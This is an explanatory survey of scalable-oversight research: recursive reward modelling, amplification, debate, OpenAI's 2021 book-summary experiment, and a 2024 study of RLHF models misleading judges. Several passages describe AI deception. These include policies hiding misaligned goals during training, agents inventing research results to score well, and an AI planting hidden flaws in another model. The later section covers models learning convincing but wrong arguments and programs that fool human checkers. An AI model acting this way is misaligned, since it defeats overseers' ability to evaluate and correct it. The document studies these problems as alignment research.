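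Fewer labels do not help if the labels are wrong, but developers can use the time saved to make each one better. A developer who needs 20,000 comparisons instead of 200,000 can spend ten times as long on each in the same total time. This is enough if the judge lacked only time. For answers that people cannot assess in any reasonable time, Asghari and colleagues suggest having an AI system explain why one answer is better and a person check the explanation.

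## The 2018 proposal to train rewards with AI-assisted judges

A method that needs fewer labels still needs a judge who can tell good results from bad ones. Leike and colleagues list tasks that unaided people cannot judge, involving machine code, new genes in an ecosystem, corporate networks, folded proteins and the internal activity of a neural network. Suppose an agent rewrites the 10,000 rules that control traffic on a company's network. The manager who rates the result can see that email still works, but not whether one of the rules lets outsiders into the payroll system. She therefore gives safe and unsafe versions the same rating, and a reward model trained on her ratings learns to ignore the difference.

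In 2018, Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, in which the judge gets help from AI systems already trained on easier tasks.

### Christiano's ALBA proposal

Christiano had proposed a similar scheme, called ALBA, in 2016. He wanted a way to turn any AI technique that works into an aligned version that is nearly as efficient, and that remains so as the technique improves. Christiano (2017), in *Scalable AI control*, argues that without such a version, developers have an incentive to skimp on alignment. For reinforcement learning, the main difficulty is to produce a reward function, and ALBA tries to build one in stages:

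1. An expert trains a weak agent, for example by demonstrating the task or giving feedback.
2. The expert and the agent work together, and think for longer, to find better decisions.
3. The expert and the agent together train a stronger agent, and the process repeats.

Christiano wrote that this works only if a person and an agent, given extra time, together outperform the agent alone and remain aligned. If they do no better than the agent, its successor has nothing to learn from them, and if they pursue the wrong goal, the successor learns that goal. One objection is that an agent may not stay aligned as it becomes more capable. A reward that matches human happiness in ordinary circumstances may no longer match it in situations that only a more capable agent can bring about. Christiano named the function in his sample code "hopefully_aligned_agent" and didn't claim to have solved this problem.

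### Agents that help to judge other agents

In recursive reward modelling, people only have to judge outcomes. The user trains agent $A_1$ with ordinary reward modelling, as in the 2017 experiments. After that, each agent helps the user judge the next one. If $x$ is an outcome, such as a finished set of network rules, and $H$ is the user's judgement, the labels are

$$\text{label}_1(x) = H(x), \qquad \text{label}_k(x) = H\big(x, A_{k-1}(x)\big) \quad \text{for } k \geq 2$$

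where $A_{k-1}(x)$ is the previous agent's report on the outcome. Agent $A_k$ then learns from these labels through a reward model, as before. The report might summarise a large amount of data, supply background information, interpret what is happening inside $A_k$, or answer a smaller question that the user has set.

Agent $A_{k-1}$ therefore learns a different task from agent $A_k$. An agent that helps judge network rules doesn't have to be able to write them. The user divides up only the evaluation, and $A_k$ can produce the outcome by any method.

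Leike and colleagues describe the agents as trained one after another because this is easier to explain. They expect that training them together may work better, because the assistant would then practise on the kind of output it will have to assess. The agents could also be copies of one network.

The 2018 proposal compares recursive reward modelling to a company in which managers evaluate their staff with help from other teams. The user teaches employees to do their jobs, teaches managers to evaluate them, and gives instructions to the chief executive. As the number of levels grows, the user does a smaller share of the evaluation and leaves more of the details to assistants she has come to trust. The comparison assumes that every employee is very competent, which real companies cannot count on.

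### The two assumptions

The proposal assumes that a reward model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough. In support, Leike and colleagues point out that most people can learn what others want. Machine learning systems have also learned other concepts that are hard to define, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, from enough labelled examples.

The proposal also includes a simple proof that a suitable reward function exists if acceptable behaviour is possible. A function that gives a reward only for histories in which the agent behaves acceptably would lead a perfect agent to behave acceptably. But the proof doesn't show that a network could represent this function or learn it from a practical number of labels.

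The proposal also assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. If so, people can train agents to do things they cannot do themselves, as with the backflip. The assistant's task would also be easier than the task of the agent it helps judge, so each agent could help train a more capable one.

Leike and colleagues acknowledge an exception for tasks with very few possible outcomes, such as yes-or-no questions. Suppose a user asks whether a route along the roads on a map can visit each of 20 towns exactly once and return to the start. An agent can answer in one word, but a judge has to solve the problem to check the answer. Leike and colleagues reply that the user can also ask for an explanation, which is typically easier to evaluate than to produce.

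This works well if the answer is yes, because the explanation is then a route and the judge only has to check its 20 roads, whereas the agent had to search among about 61 quadrillion possible orders. If the answer is no, the explanation has to rule out every order, and nobody knows a general way to do that with a proof short enough to check quickly.

Explanations help even less with questions such as whether a merger will pay off in ten years. The judge can check that the reasoning is coherent, but coherent reasoning can lead to a wrong answer. So the reply holds only when the explanation contains evidence the judge can check.

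Leike and colleagues present their proposal as a research direction and warn that it is not a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out. They consider only one agent and one user, and leave open whose preferences an agent should follow when people disagree. Five years later, in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) told his audience that he had some ideas for making progress but no solutions to present.

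### How a user would judge a novel

Leike and colleagues' main example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. They suggest assistants that summarise the plot, describe how the characters develop, assess the flow of the prose, and check spelling and grammar. Most educated people could do this work, and each report is much shorter than a novel. The table adds illustrative details of how a user might train these assistants and use their reports.

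| Assistant | What it reports | How the user trains it | What the user decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plot | A two-page summary, with any contradictions | Compares summaries of a short story she has read | Whether the story makes sense and holds her interest |
| Characters | How each main character changes, with page numbers | Compares accounts of a character in the same story | Whether the changes are believable |
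| Prose | An assessment of the flow, with the best and worst passages | Compares assessments of a chapter she has read | Whether the book would be pleasant to read |
| Language | A list of spelling and grammar mistakes | Compares lists of mistakes for a page she has checked | Whether the text is clean enough |

Each assistant learns from these comparisons by ordinary reward modelling. The novelist then starts to write. For each pair of novels, the user reads the two sets of reports, looks up some of the passages they cite and chooses the better novel. The novelist learns from her choices in the same way.

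Suppose training the novelist takes 1,000 comparisons between two novels, and each novel takes ten hours to read. Without assistants, the user would read 2,000 novels, which takes 20,000 hours. If she can judge each novel from the assistants' reports in 15 minutes, the comparisons take 500 hours. Training the four assistants with 1,000 comparisons each, at three minutes per comparison, adds 200 hours. The total is 700 hours, or 3.5 per cent of the original time.

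One level of assistance may not be enough, however. The user trained the plot assistant on short stories, and she cannot check its summary of a whole novel without reading the novel. If other assistants summarised each chapter, she could compare the plot summary with the chapter summaries. Researchers at OpenAI tested a method like this on real books in 2021.

The user's verdict also depends on accurate reports. If the plot assistant misses that a character who dies in chapter 3 speaks in chapter 30, the user may reward the mistake. Leike and colleagues left open whether such errors would grow from one agent to the next.

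### Why the evaluation must leave nothing out

Leike and colleagues point out that the assistants' reports must cover every important aspect of the outcome. If the user neglects an aspect, the new agent may change it in any direction, including a harmful one.

Another of their examples, an agent that runs experiments and writes research papers, illustrates the danger. They propose an assistant that reviews whether the agent performed the experiments correctly, whether the paper is clear, interesting and novel, and whether it reports the results accurately. Suppose the user forgets about accuracy, and the agent could submit either of two papers:

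| | Clarity | Interest | Novelty | Total without accuracy | Accuracy | Total with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest results | 8 | 5 | 5 | 18 | 10 | 28 |
| Invented results | 8 | 9 | 9 | 26 | 0 | 26 |

Without a score for accuracy, training favours the invented results, because the agent can make the paper more interesting and novel by giving up accuracy.

Leike and colleagues hope that recursive reward modelling can also help with this problem. One agent could propose how to divide up the evaluation, and another could point out what the proposal omits. The user could also judge the proposal by its real-world results. But the user still has to recognise that a missing item matters, and real-world results may come too late. For example, other researchers might take years to find that they cannot reproduce an experiment.

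Even with a complete set of reports, the user has to decide how to combine them into a verdict. A novel may have a clear plot, believable characters and good prose but still be too much like another book.

### An analogy with logical formulas

Leike and colleagues compare recursive reward modelling to solving logical formulas, an analogy they took from Geoffrey Irving and colleagues' work on debate. To keep it simple, they assume that the user either accepts or rejects an outcome. Let $\varphi(x)$ mean that outcome $x$ passes the user's check. Reward modelling without assistance is then like solving

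$$\exists x\; \varphi(x)$$

which means "there is an $x$ that passes". The agent proposes $x$ and the user checks it. The round trip through 20 towns has this form, with the route as $x$.

With one assistant, the formula becomes

$$\exists x\, \forall y\; \varphi(x, y)$$

In the network example, $x$ is a set of rules, $y$ is an attempted attack, and $\varphi(x,y)$ means that the user sees the attack fail. The formula then means that some set of rules stops every attack. The user could never try every attack, so agent $A_2$ proposes the rules and agent $A_1$ looks for an attack that gets through. If $A_1$ always finds such an attack when one exists, the user only has to test the one it proposes, because if that attack fails, every other attack would fail too.

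A third agent adds another quantifier, the logical term for "there is" and "for all":

$$\exists x\, \forall y\, \exists z\; \varphi(x, y, z)$$

Now $A_3$ proposes the rules, $A_2$ proposes an attack and $A_1$ proposes a countermeasure $z$ that the company's staff could take. The user checks whether the countermeasure stops the attack. In general, $k$ agents correspond to a formula with $k$ alternating quantifiers.

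Leike and colleagues draw two lessons from this. First, most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that some problems are hard to solve even though proposed solutions are easy to check. This supports the assumption that evaluation is often easier than production. Second, mathematicians can write nearly every formal statement they care about with a finite number of alternating quantifiers, which suggests that the method could cover a very wide range of tasks.

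But the analogy does not prove that the method would work. Nobody has proved that P and NP are different, and even a proof would concern the hardest cases of formal problems. It would not show that a novel is easier to judge than to write.

The formulas also assume that the user's check is always right. If she misreads the outcome of an attack, the agents learn to satisfy her mistaken check.

Finally, a single attack can substitute for checking all attacks only if the assistant is optimal. Suppose $A_1$ finds the weakness in 80 per cent of unsafe sets of rules, and the other 20 per cent pass. Training makes $A_2$ more likely to produce whatever passes, so $A_2$ may come to favour rules with weaknesses that $A_1$ tends to miss. Further training might help $A_1$ find them, but the analogy doesn't guarantee that $A_1$ would keep up.

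### Iterated amplification and debate

Recursive reward modelling is a form of iterated amplification, a broader framework that Christiano and colleagues described in 2018. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) defines amplifying a model $M$ as having a person answer a question with access to $M$. In the simplest version, the developer trains $M$ to imitate the person's assisted answers, then repeats the process with the improved model. Leike and colleagues use the example of estimating the number of pineapples in Denmark. The person asks the model how many people live there, how many pineapples each eats in a year, and how long a pineapple stays in storage. If the answers are six million, two and one week, the estimate is $6{,}000{,}000 \times 2 / 52$, or about 230,000. A model trained on many such estimates can learn to give them directly, and the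 person can then use it to answer harder questions. OpenAI tried iterated amplification on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path between two points by combining shorter paths, but used an algorithm in place of a human judge. Leike and colleagues thought that imitating an expert's reasoning might produce more trustworthy agents than recursive reward modelling, because people could follow the steps, but that imitation might not be economically competitive.

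Debate, which Irving and colleagues also proposed in 2018, trains two copies of a model to argue about a question in front of a human judge. They take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which copy contributed the most true and useful ones. The method assumes that telling the truth is easier for the model than lying. In an early experiment on images of handwritten digits, the debaters improved the accuracy of a judge program that could see only a few pixels. Leike and colleagues asked whether the assumption would hold for claims that are hard to check, and whether people could judge debaters more persuasive than themselves. Hubinger adds that a true position may be harder to defend because it has more parts. In theory, arbitrarily strong debaters who can cross-examine earlier versions of each other can convince a judge with limited computing time of the answer to any problem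 in NEXP. This class is much larger than NP and includes problems whose solutions would take far too long to read. Hubinger describes recursive reward modelling as reaching NP, but cautions that the difference may matter little in practice because no real model is arbitrarily strong.

### Good behaviour for the wrong reasons

Hubinger, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, separates two questions about alignment. Outer alignment concerns whether people would like the result if a model pursued its training objective. Inner alignment concerns whether training produces a model that pursues that objective. An agent might have a different goal but behave well during training. It would earn the same rewards as an agent that shares the user's aims, so better judgement of outcomes would not reveal the difference.

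Hubinger therefore combines recursive reward modelling with relaxed adversarial training. The user and the previous agent examine the new agent with transparency tools, methods for working out what a neural network is computing, to look for deception and for situations in which the agent would do something catastrophic. Training then lowers their estimate of the probability of such behaviour. Hubinger thinks inner alignment would depend mostly on how well this addition works. Leike and colleagues allowed users to give feedback on an agent's thinking but did not require it, and noted that giving such feedback could be difficult.

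Inspecting a model for deception could be harder with recursive reward modelling than with imitation. One way to rule out deception might be to verify that the model is myopic, meaning that it doesn't choose its present output to influence what happens later. Recursive reward modelling can reward an agent for plans that take many steps to produce results, so inspectors might have to verify that it optimises for each episode separately, which could be much harder than checking each step. If the agents optimise for results beyond their own episode, they might also compete for control over the final outcome.

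Hubinger also sees advantages. People only have to give feedback, not demonstrations, and the agents may have ideas that no human would. Reward modelling might also produce assistants that are better at using transparency tools. But Hubinger considers it "a very open question" whether the overall objective would be a good one.

Leike and colleagues had already acknowledged that an agent may behave badly even with a correct reward function. They suggested testing, interpretability research and formal verification as ways to establish trust in an agent. They also argued that keeping the reward model separate from the policy helps, because developers can examine the reward model on its own. That would help developers catch a reward model that has learned the wrong thing, but not a policy with a different goal from the one the reward model rewards. Hubinger's argument shows that a user who judges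 only outcomes could not detect such a policy, though it doesn't show that such policies are likely to arise.

### Is alignment research easier to judge than to do?

In 2022, Leike, by then at OpenAI, argued for a more modest goal. Recursive reward modelling only had to work well enough to supervise AI systems that do alignment research, rather than for every task. Those systems could then help find better methods. This made it important to know whether alignment research is easier to evaluate than to produce.

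In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike argued that in many fields evaluating work is easier than producing it. Sports fans can recognise a great move they could never make, and customers can compare smartphones they could not build. He also cited an experiment at NeurIPS, the machine learning conference, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. A paper typically takes more than 1,000 hours to produce and perhaps 12 hours in total to review, yet the committees agreed on 77 per cent of accept-or-reject decisions.

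That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the two committees would agree 62.5 per cent of the time if each accepted a quarter of the papers at random. Agreement also doesn't show that either committee was right. Still, the experiment suggests that a short review gives some information about quality.

Leike also gave counterexamples. It is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a squiggle is your signature, and easier to encrypt a picture of a dog than to recognise that some data is an encrypted picture of a dog.

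His earlier post *A minimal viable product for alignment* had already drawn an objection based on Goodhart's law. Training a system to produce research that looks promising to a reviewer also rewards research that fools the reviewer. In one commenter's invented example, $2^{200}$ possible proposals look promising but only $2^{100}$ of them are correct, so a system that picks a promising proposal at random would be right only once in $2^{100}$ attempts. Another commenter replied that the same argument would apply to human researchers, whose promising ideas are far more reliable than that. This commenter thought that fooling a reviewer is easier than doing good work if the review is short, but soon becomes harder if the review is long and well-informed critics look for flaws.

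Leike replied that if alignment proposals are not easier to evaluate than to generate, "we're in pretty big trouble" anyway, because a person who found a good solution would be unable to convince anyone else to use it. Other commenters objected that a model trained to get the highest score, unlike people who may make honest mistakes, may produce proposals whose flaws are especially hard to see. Leike conceded this was a fair point.

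He also distinguished two versions of the assumption. If people could reliably reject every bad proposal by themselves, ordinary reward modelling would be enough, but he thought this unlikely. Recursive reward modelling needs only the weaker assumption that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them.

Leike was generally optimistic about the weaker claim, but he acknowledged that deliberate deception could make evaluation much harder. For example, an AI system could plant a hidden weakness in another model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know the technique would miss it. Leike wrote that if reviewers cannot safely run a suspicious program, rewriting it from scratch might be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

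## The 2021 book-summary experiment

Three years after the proposal, an OpenAI team managed by Leike and Christiano tried something close to recursive reward modelling on whole novels. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise books, using feedback from labellers who had not read them in full. OpenAI called this the "first large-scale empirical work on scaling alignment techniques" in its announcement, *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021).

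The training books averaged more than 100,000 words, but GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, or roughly 1,500 words. Labellers could read a whole book, but it took them more than 12 hours on average, and summarising it took over an hour more.

### Cutting a book into a tree of tasks

Wu and colleagues dealt with both limits through task decomposition, splitting a task into smaller ones whose answers help a person do or judge the whole. A program with fixed rules cuts the book into chunks of about 600 tokens, at chapter breaks or other gaps where possible. The model summarises each chunk. The program then joins 10 to 13 of these summaries, the model summarises the result, and the process repeats until one summary of the whole book remains.

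The tasks form a tree. Those at the leaves each summarise a chunk of the book's text, and the one at the root produces the final summary. A task's height is the length of the longest path from it down to a leaf, and its depth is the length of the path from it up to the root, so leaves have height 0 and the root has depth 0. An average book gives roughly the following tree, where the number of tasks at height 2 is estimated from the group sizes.

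| Height | Depth | Tasks | Input | Longest summary allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | About 200 | A chunk of about 600 tokens | 128 tokens |
| 1 | 2 | About 20 | 10 to 13 chunk summaries | 192 tokens |
| 2 | 1 | About 3 | Up to 8 summaries from height 1 | 384 tokens |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | The summaries from height 2 | 384 tokens |

Dynamically Typed's short online article *OpenAI Summarizing Books* gives the word counts for each stage of summarizing *Romeo and Juliet*. The play's 25,433 words became 72 summaries totalling 5,809 words, then 7 summaries totalling 692 words, and finally one summary of 116 words.

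A chunk from late in a book may make little sense by itself, so the model also receives the preceding summaries at the same depth, as many as fit in its input. To summarise pages 5 and 6, for example, it receives its summaries of pages 1 to 4, followed by those two pages.

### One comparison, from chunk to policy

Suppose the program has cut 12 chunks from the start of a novel, about 7,200 tokens in all. A comparison at height 1 then works as follows:

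1. The best model available summarises each chunk. The program joins the 12 summaries into a text $s$ of at most 1,536 tokens.
2. The model in training writes two summaries of $s$, with enough randomness that they differ.
3. A labeller reads $s$ and the two summaries, but not the novel, and picks the summary that makes better use of its length. The instructions ask for coverage, accuracy and coherence and, higher in the tree, for themes rather than lists of events.
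4. The reward model learns from this choice, as in 2017, to give the preferred summary a higher score $\hat r(s, y)$ than the other one.
5. During reinforcement learning, the policy $\pi$ writes a summary $y$ of a text like $s$ and receives the reward

$$\hat r(s, y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid s)}{\pi_0(y \mid s)}$$

The second term is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. In most runs $\beta$ was 0.02.

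The labeller judges $y$ only as a summary of $s$. If a chunk summary leaves out the murder weapon, the labeller cannot know that anything is missing, and if it names the wrong murderer, the labeller should prefer the summary that repeats the mistake, because it is faithful to $s$. Ideally, Wu and colleagues would have had people judge each summary against the corresponding part of the book, using the model's summaries as an aid and looking up the original when needed. They chose the simpler version because their models had short context windows and the alternative would have complicated both the software and the labellers' work.

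Each task was also a separate episode with its own reward, so a bad summary at height 1 did not lower the reward for the chunk summaries whose errors had caused it.

### Training from the first chunks upward

Every label above the leaves depends on model-written summaries, and bad ones waste the labeller's time. Wu and colleagues therefore began with the first leaves, the 10 to 13 chunks that open a book. Once those summaries looked reasonable, they added the height 1 task that combines them, which completes the first subtree. They then trained on tasks from the full tree. They had no formal rule for when to move on, and did so when the model seemed good enough.

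Starting training low in the tree also limits what Wu and colleagues call auto-induced distributional shift, in which a model's own outputs change the kind of input it receives. At height 1, the model trains on chunk summaries written by an earlier model. When it later summarises a book alone, it works from its own chunk summaries, which differ from those it trained on, and its height 1 summaries then alter the inputs at height 2. The effect is stronger later in the book and higher in the tree. Wu and colleagues did not measure it systematically, but they found that extra training on chunks generally improved the ratings of height 1 summaries as well.

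A model trained on only the first subtree did about as well on whole books as one trained on the full tree, even though it had received no labels for anything beyond the opening of a book or above height 1. This may be because the tasks are so alike. Each one turns a text into a shorter text in the same format.

The last 175-billion-parameter model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it, so Wu and colleagues used the earlier model for their remaining results. They suggested that labels from high in the tree may have been noisier, because labellers agreed less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. Another possible cause was that chunks made up only about a third of the tasks in reinforcement learning, compared with nearly nine-tenths of the tasks in a real tree. That explanation is unlikely, though, because the last model had worse ratings at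 every height. Wu and colleagues also could not rule out a programming error or chance.

### What the labels cost

The project used about 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons in all. A demonstration is a summary that a labeller writes for the model to imitate. Wu and colleagues estimate that reading and summarising a whole book takes over 50 times as long as one task in the tree, so their labellers could have summarised at most 2,000 books in the same time. At 13 hours per book, that is up to about 26,000 hours of labelling, or 13 working years.

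The factor of 50 applies to each data point, but judging a whole book would take longer with decomposition than without it. A tree has roughly 220 tasks, and a demonstration or a set of three comparisons generally took 10 to 15 minutes. Labelling the whole tree would therefore take about 37 to 55 hours, whereas a person can read and summarise the book in 13 hours. The method saves time because people label only a small sample of tasks and the model applies what it learns to the rest. Christiano considered this the main point for alignment, because the number of labels need not grow with the length of the book, or perhaps need grow only with its logarithm. The advantage would be smaller if each reader judged many summaries of the same book, because the reading time would be spread across them.

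Wu and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with imitation for the same amount of human work, using six-billion-parameter models and testing them only on the first leaves. Reinforcement learning with 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as imitation with 10,000 demonstrations. With 10,000 of each, it did significantly better than imitation with 20,000 demonstrations. The same trained labellers produced both kinds of data, whereas Stiennon and colleagues had compared their models with reference summaries from Reddit, which were often poor.

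Comparisons were also quicker than demonstrations. A demonstration on a chunk took about 6.5 minutes including reading, and a comparison took 1.8, because labellers usually compared three summaries of the same chunk. At these rates, the 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons took about 1,380 hours, while 20,000 demonstrations would take about 2,170. Comparisons were only more useful once the model was already fairly good. For a model that still writes poor summaries, the first several thousand demonstrations are about as useful as comparisons.

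### Ratings from people who had read the books

For the final test, Wu and colleagues took the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, all too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. Two labellers read each book in full and wrote their own summaries, then rated each other's summaries and the models' from 1 to 7. They agreed nearly 80 per cent of the time on which model summaries were better.

Over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6, which OpenAI describes as similar to the average human-written summary, and over 15 per cent scored 5. On average, the model's summaries were significantly worse than human ones. The paper's abstract reports the share scoring 6 as about 5 per cent of books, while the results section reports it as over 5 per cent of summaries. Each model wrote three summaries per book, so 5 per cent means either two books out of 40 or six summaries out of 120.

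Even a summary that scored 6 could contain a clear mistake. In one such summary, of *Dear Edward*, a boy who survives a plane crash receives a letter from a man named Mark about money in his will. According to the human summary, Mark was a passenger, the boy was the only survivor, and Mark's brother passed on the money. A summary of *In an Instant* that scored 2 was more confused. The narrator, Finn, is a girl who dies in a crash and watches over her family as a ghost, but in the model's summary the crash kills her friend Mo, who later appears at a wedding.

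Mix-ups between characters were the most frequent and serious problem that labellers reported. The models also tended to list events instead of connecting them into a story, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. Nonfiction was easier to summarise, and all six nonfiction books were among the 11 with the highest average ratings.

At 175 billion parameters, the models trained with reinforcement learning did significantly better than the model trained only to imitate. But they had also learned from far more data, so the controlled experiment on chunks is better evidence that comparisons help.

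### The BookSum and NarrativeQA results

BookSum tests summaries of famous older books against reference summaries from study guides. The table gives ROUGE scores, which count the words and word sequences that a summary shares with the reference, and BERTScore, which uses a neural network to compare their meaning. The final summaries were much shorter than the references, so Wu and colleagues joined the summaries from depth 1 and submitted those instead.

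| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier trained model (T5) | 39.5 | 7.7 | 13.8 | 0.060 |
| 6 billion parameters, full tree | 36.8 | 7.2 | 14.8 | 0.125 |
| 175 billion parameters, full tree | 41.5 | 10.5 | 16.9 | 0.182 |
| 175 billion parameters, first subtree | 43.2 | 10.6 | 17.1 | 0.178 |

These were the best results in 2021, but Wu and colleagues could not rule out that GPT-3 had seen the books in pretraining. It had memorized details of some famous ones. When they renamed many of the characters in a Harry Potter book, including Voldemort, the model still translated "you-know-who" as Voldemort.

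On NarrativeQA, a benchmark of questions about books and film scripts, a separate model answered using only the summaries. It scored 21.0 on ROUGE-L, well below the best earlier system's 32.0. OpenAI amended its original claim about this benchmark after learning of the better earlier work. GPT-3 matched or beat the published systems on most measures without any summary, so memory distorts this test too.

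In a small manual check, the ordinary final summaries contained the correct answers to 10 of 100 questions. Wu and colleagues then reran the whole tree for each question, giving the model the question at every step. This version answered 29 correctly. The ordinary procedure had evidently discarded many answers because the model was summarizing without the questions.

### Details that matter only later

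The same thing happens when a detail matters because of something elsewhere in the book. In a murder mystery, the model may omit a missing button from its summary of chapter 2, and it cannot restore that detail when it reaches the detective's explanation in chapter 30. Wu and colleagues also describe a love or resentment that builds through many moments. Each is too minor for a chapter summary, but together they may be the book's main theme.

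Missing context can also produce false statements. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the main character's hand. The model was given only that passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal, but the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. In the final summary of *Romeo and Juliet*, Romeo buys poison to kill Juliet at her grave, but in the play he buys it to kill himself. The mistake probably comes from a line in which he tells the poison that he must use it at Juliet's grave.

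Christiano accepted that this way of cutting up a book would give worse summaries than training a model on the whole task, and he thought good summaries would need more sophisticated decompositions. For instance, if a character appears in chapter 2 but not in the summary of chapter 1, the system should be able to query a model that was given chapter 1 to find out who the character is. The result with questions supports his view, although each question needed a new tree. In retrospect, he thought the team should probably have started with something more complicated.

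Christiano also expected that many problems would not divide cleanly. Decomposition can spare a person from reading the whole book, but it doesn't help people judge a task that has no good division. The developer then has to fall back on proxies for the whole task, which brings back the risk of reward hacking. For example, if an AI system's plan were too large for anyone to understand, the developer would reward it for scoring well once carried out, instead of asking beforehand whether it looks good.

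### How much of the 2018 proposal it tested

Wu and colleagues consider their method a form of recursive reward modelling if the lower summaries are meant to help a person evaluate the higher ones. People judged text with help from models that other people had already trained, and could do so several levels up. The final ratings are also a stronger test than most reward-model studies offer, because the raters had read the books and could see errors that the training labels had missed.

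However, the experiment left out much of what makes the proposal difficult. A program divided the work by a fixed rule, so nobody had to decide which aspects of a summary needed checking. In the 2018 example of a fantasy novelist, the assistants do different work from the novelist, but here one model did the same task at every level. Its summaries gave labellers a source to judge against rather than a report on the summary they were evaluating. An assistant trained to find mistakes might have sent the labeller back to the passage about Romeo's poison.

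The success of the first-subtree model also weakens the evidence for oversight across several levels. The people who labelled its training data judged chunks directly or had one level of assistance. Higher in the tree, the model relied on what it had learned lower down, and adding labels at those higher levels brought no clear improvement. Wu and colleagues also did not train a comparison model on whole books, which they thought would probably have been infeasible with simple methods.

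An OpenAI spokesperson told VentureBeat that the method was an effective "recipe" for helping people supervise many other tasks. Summarising is unusually convenient, though, because a summary of summaries is still a summary, while a scientific paper can't be divided into smaller scientific papers. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) argues that having humans break tasks into parts is hard to extend to complex tasks, and proposes training a stronger AI system to find parts that a human-level AI system can easily judge.

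### Books that fit in the context window

Later researchers kept the tree of summaries but did not train models to produce it. In *BooookScore*, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 summarise 100 recent books by prompting it to summarise chunks and merge the results. They compared this with updating a single running summary chunk by chunk. Merging produced 353 coherence errors, compared with 840 for updating, although the running summaries were more detailed. The annotators had not read the books, so the counts do not measure false statements that fit the story. In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, Ou and Lapata (2025) got better results by bringing passages from the source back into the merging steps. Wu and colleagues had wanted their labellers to be able to do something similar.

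The decomposition no longer has to be fixed either. In *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025), a model writes code to search a long text, divide it up and call itself on the pieces. This works on inputs more than ten times longer than the model's context window.

Models can now summarise most novels without dividing them. *Attention Flows* (2026) tested nine models on summarising 150 novels. The longest novel had 488,101 tokens, and every model had a context window of more than 500,000. A model that reads the whole book can connect the button in chapter 2 with the explanation in chapter 30, but it does not always use the text well. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) compares two models' summaries from the full text with their summaries from memory. The summaries from the full text were usually better, but in many of the tests the summaries from memory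 were better for *Hamlet*, *Ulysses* and a few other works.

Longer context windows have not reduced the time people need to read a book and check a summary against it. For *FABLES* (2024), researchers recruited people who between them had already read 26 recent books for pleasure, and collected 3,158 of their judgements on whether claims in AI summaries were true to the book. The models tested as judges could not reliably find the false claims, even when given the full text. Newer models may do better, but the checking is inherently demanding because a claim about a character's motives may depend on several widely separated chapters. *LongNovel* (2026) tests error detection in summaries of texts up to about 100,000 tokens long, focusing on errors of this kind. With the 2021 tree, a judge can at least trace an isolated claim from the final summary down to the chunk it came from. Claims in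 a summary written in a single pass cannot be traced this way unless the model also cites the passages it used.

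## AI critiques and debate as help for judges, 2022 to 2026

People who label training data usually have only minutes to decide whether an answer is right, so a policy trained on their verdicts may learn to give answers that merely look right on a brief check. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that this can happen with standard training methods, even when nobody intends to build a deceptive model. From 2022, researchers tested whether AI critiques, chat assistants and debates could make judges more accurate, with results ranging from large improvements to none.

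### More convincing but no more correct

Wen and colleagues used two tasks with known answers. The first used reading questions from QuALITY, which Bowman and colleagues had also used, cut down to two options each. The model had to choose an option and write an argument for it. The second used programming problems from APPS. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, 34 on average.

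They trained seven-billion-parameter models, first by having them imitate good examples and then by reinforcement learning. For the reading questions, they tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users choose the better of two chatbot replies.

For programming, Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's. The correlation between true correctness and human verdicts was lower, at 0.49.

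People then judged outputs from before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which were which. For the reading questions, 35 freelancers had three minutes per judgement and could see the passage. For the programs, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes and could run the code and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before and after |
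|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models themselves became hardly any more accurate. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares similar cases. With the first reward model, the judges ended up doing worse than chance.

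Lack of effort does not explain the decline. The programming judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds against 540 before training, and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71 and 90 per cent of the judges made more errors after the model was trained, depending on the task and reward.

Training changed the outputs in ways that defeated the judges' usual checks. Before training, an argument for a wrong answer might begin by defending option A and end by defending option B. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent, and their invented quotations and statistics were more believable. The programs became harder to read, so the student judges relied more on their own tests. One wrong program from the trained model passed every test its judge wrote but only 27 per cent of the official tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58 per cent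 of the official tests but failed the judge's first test.

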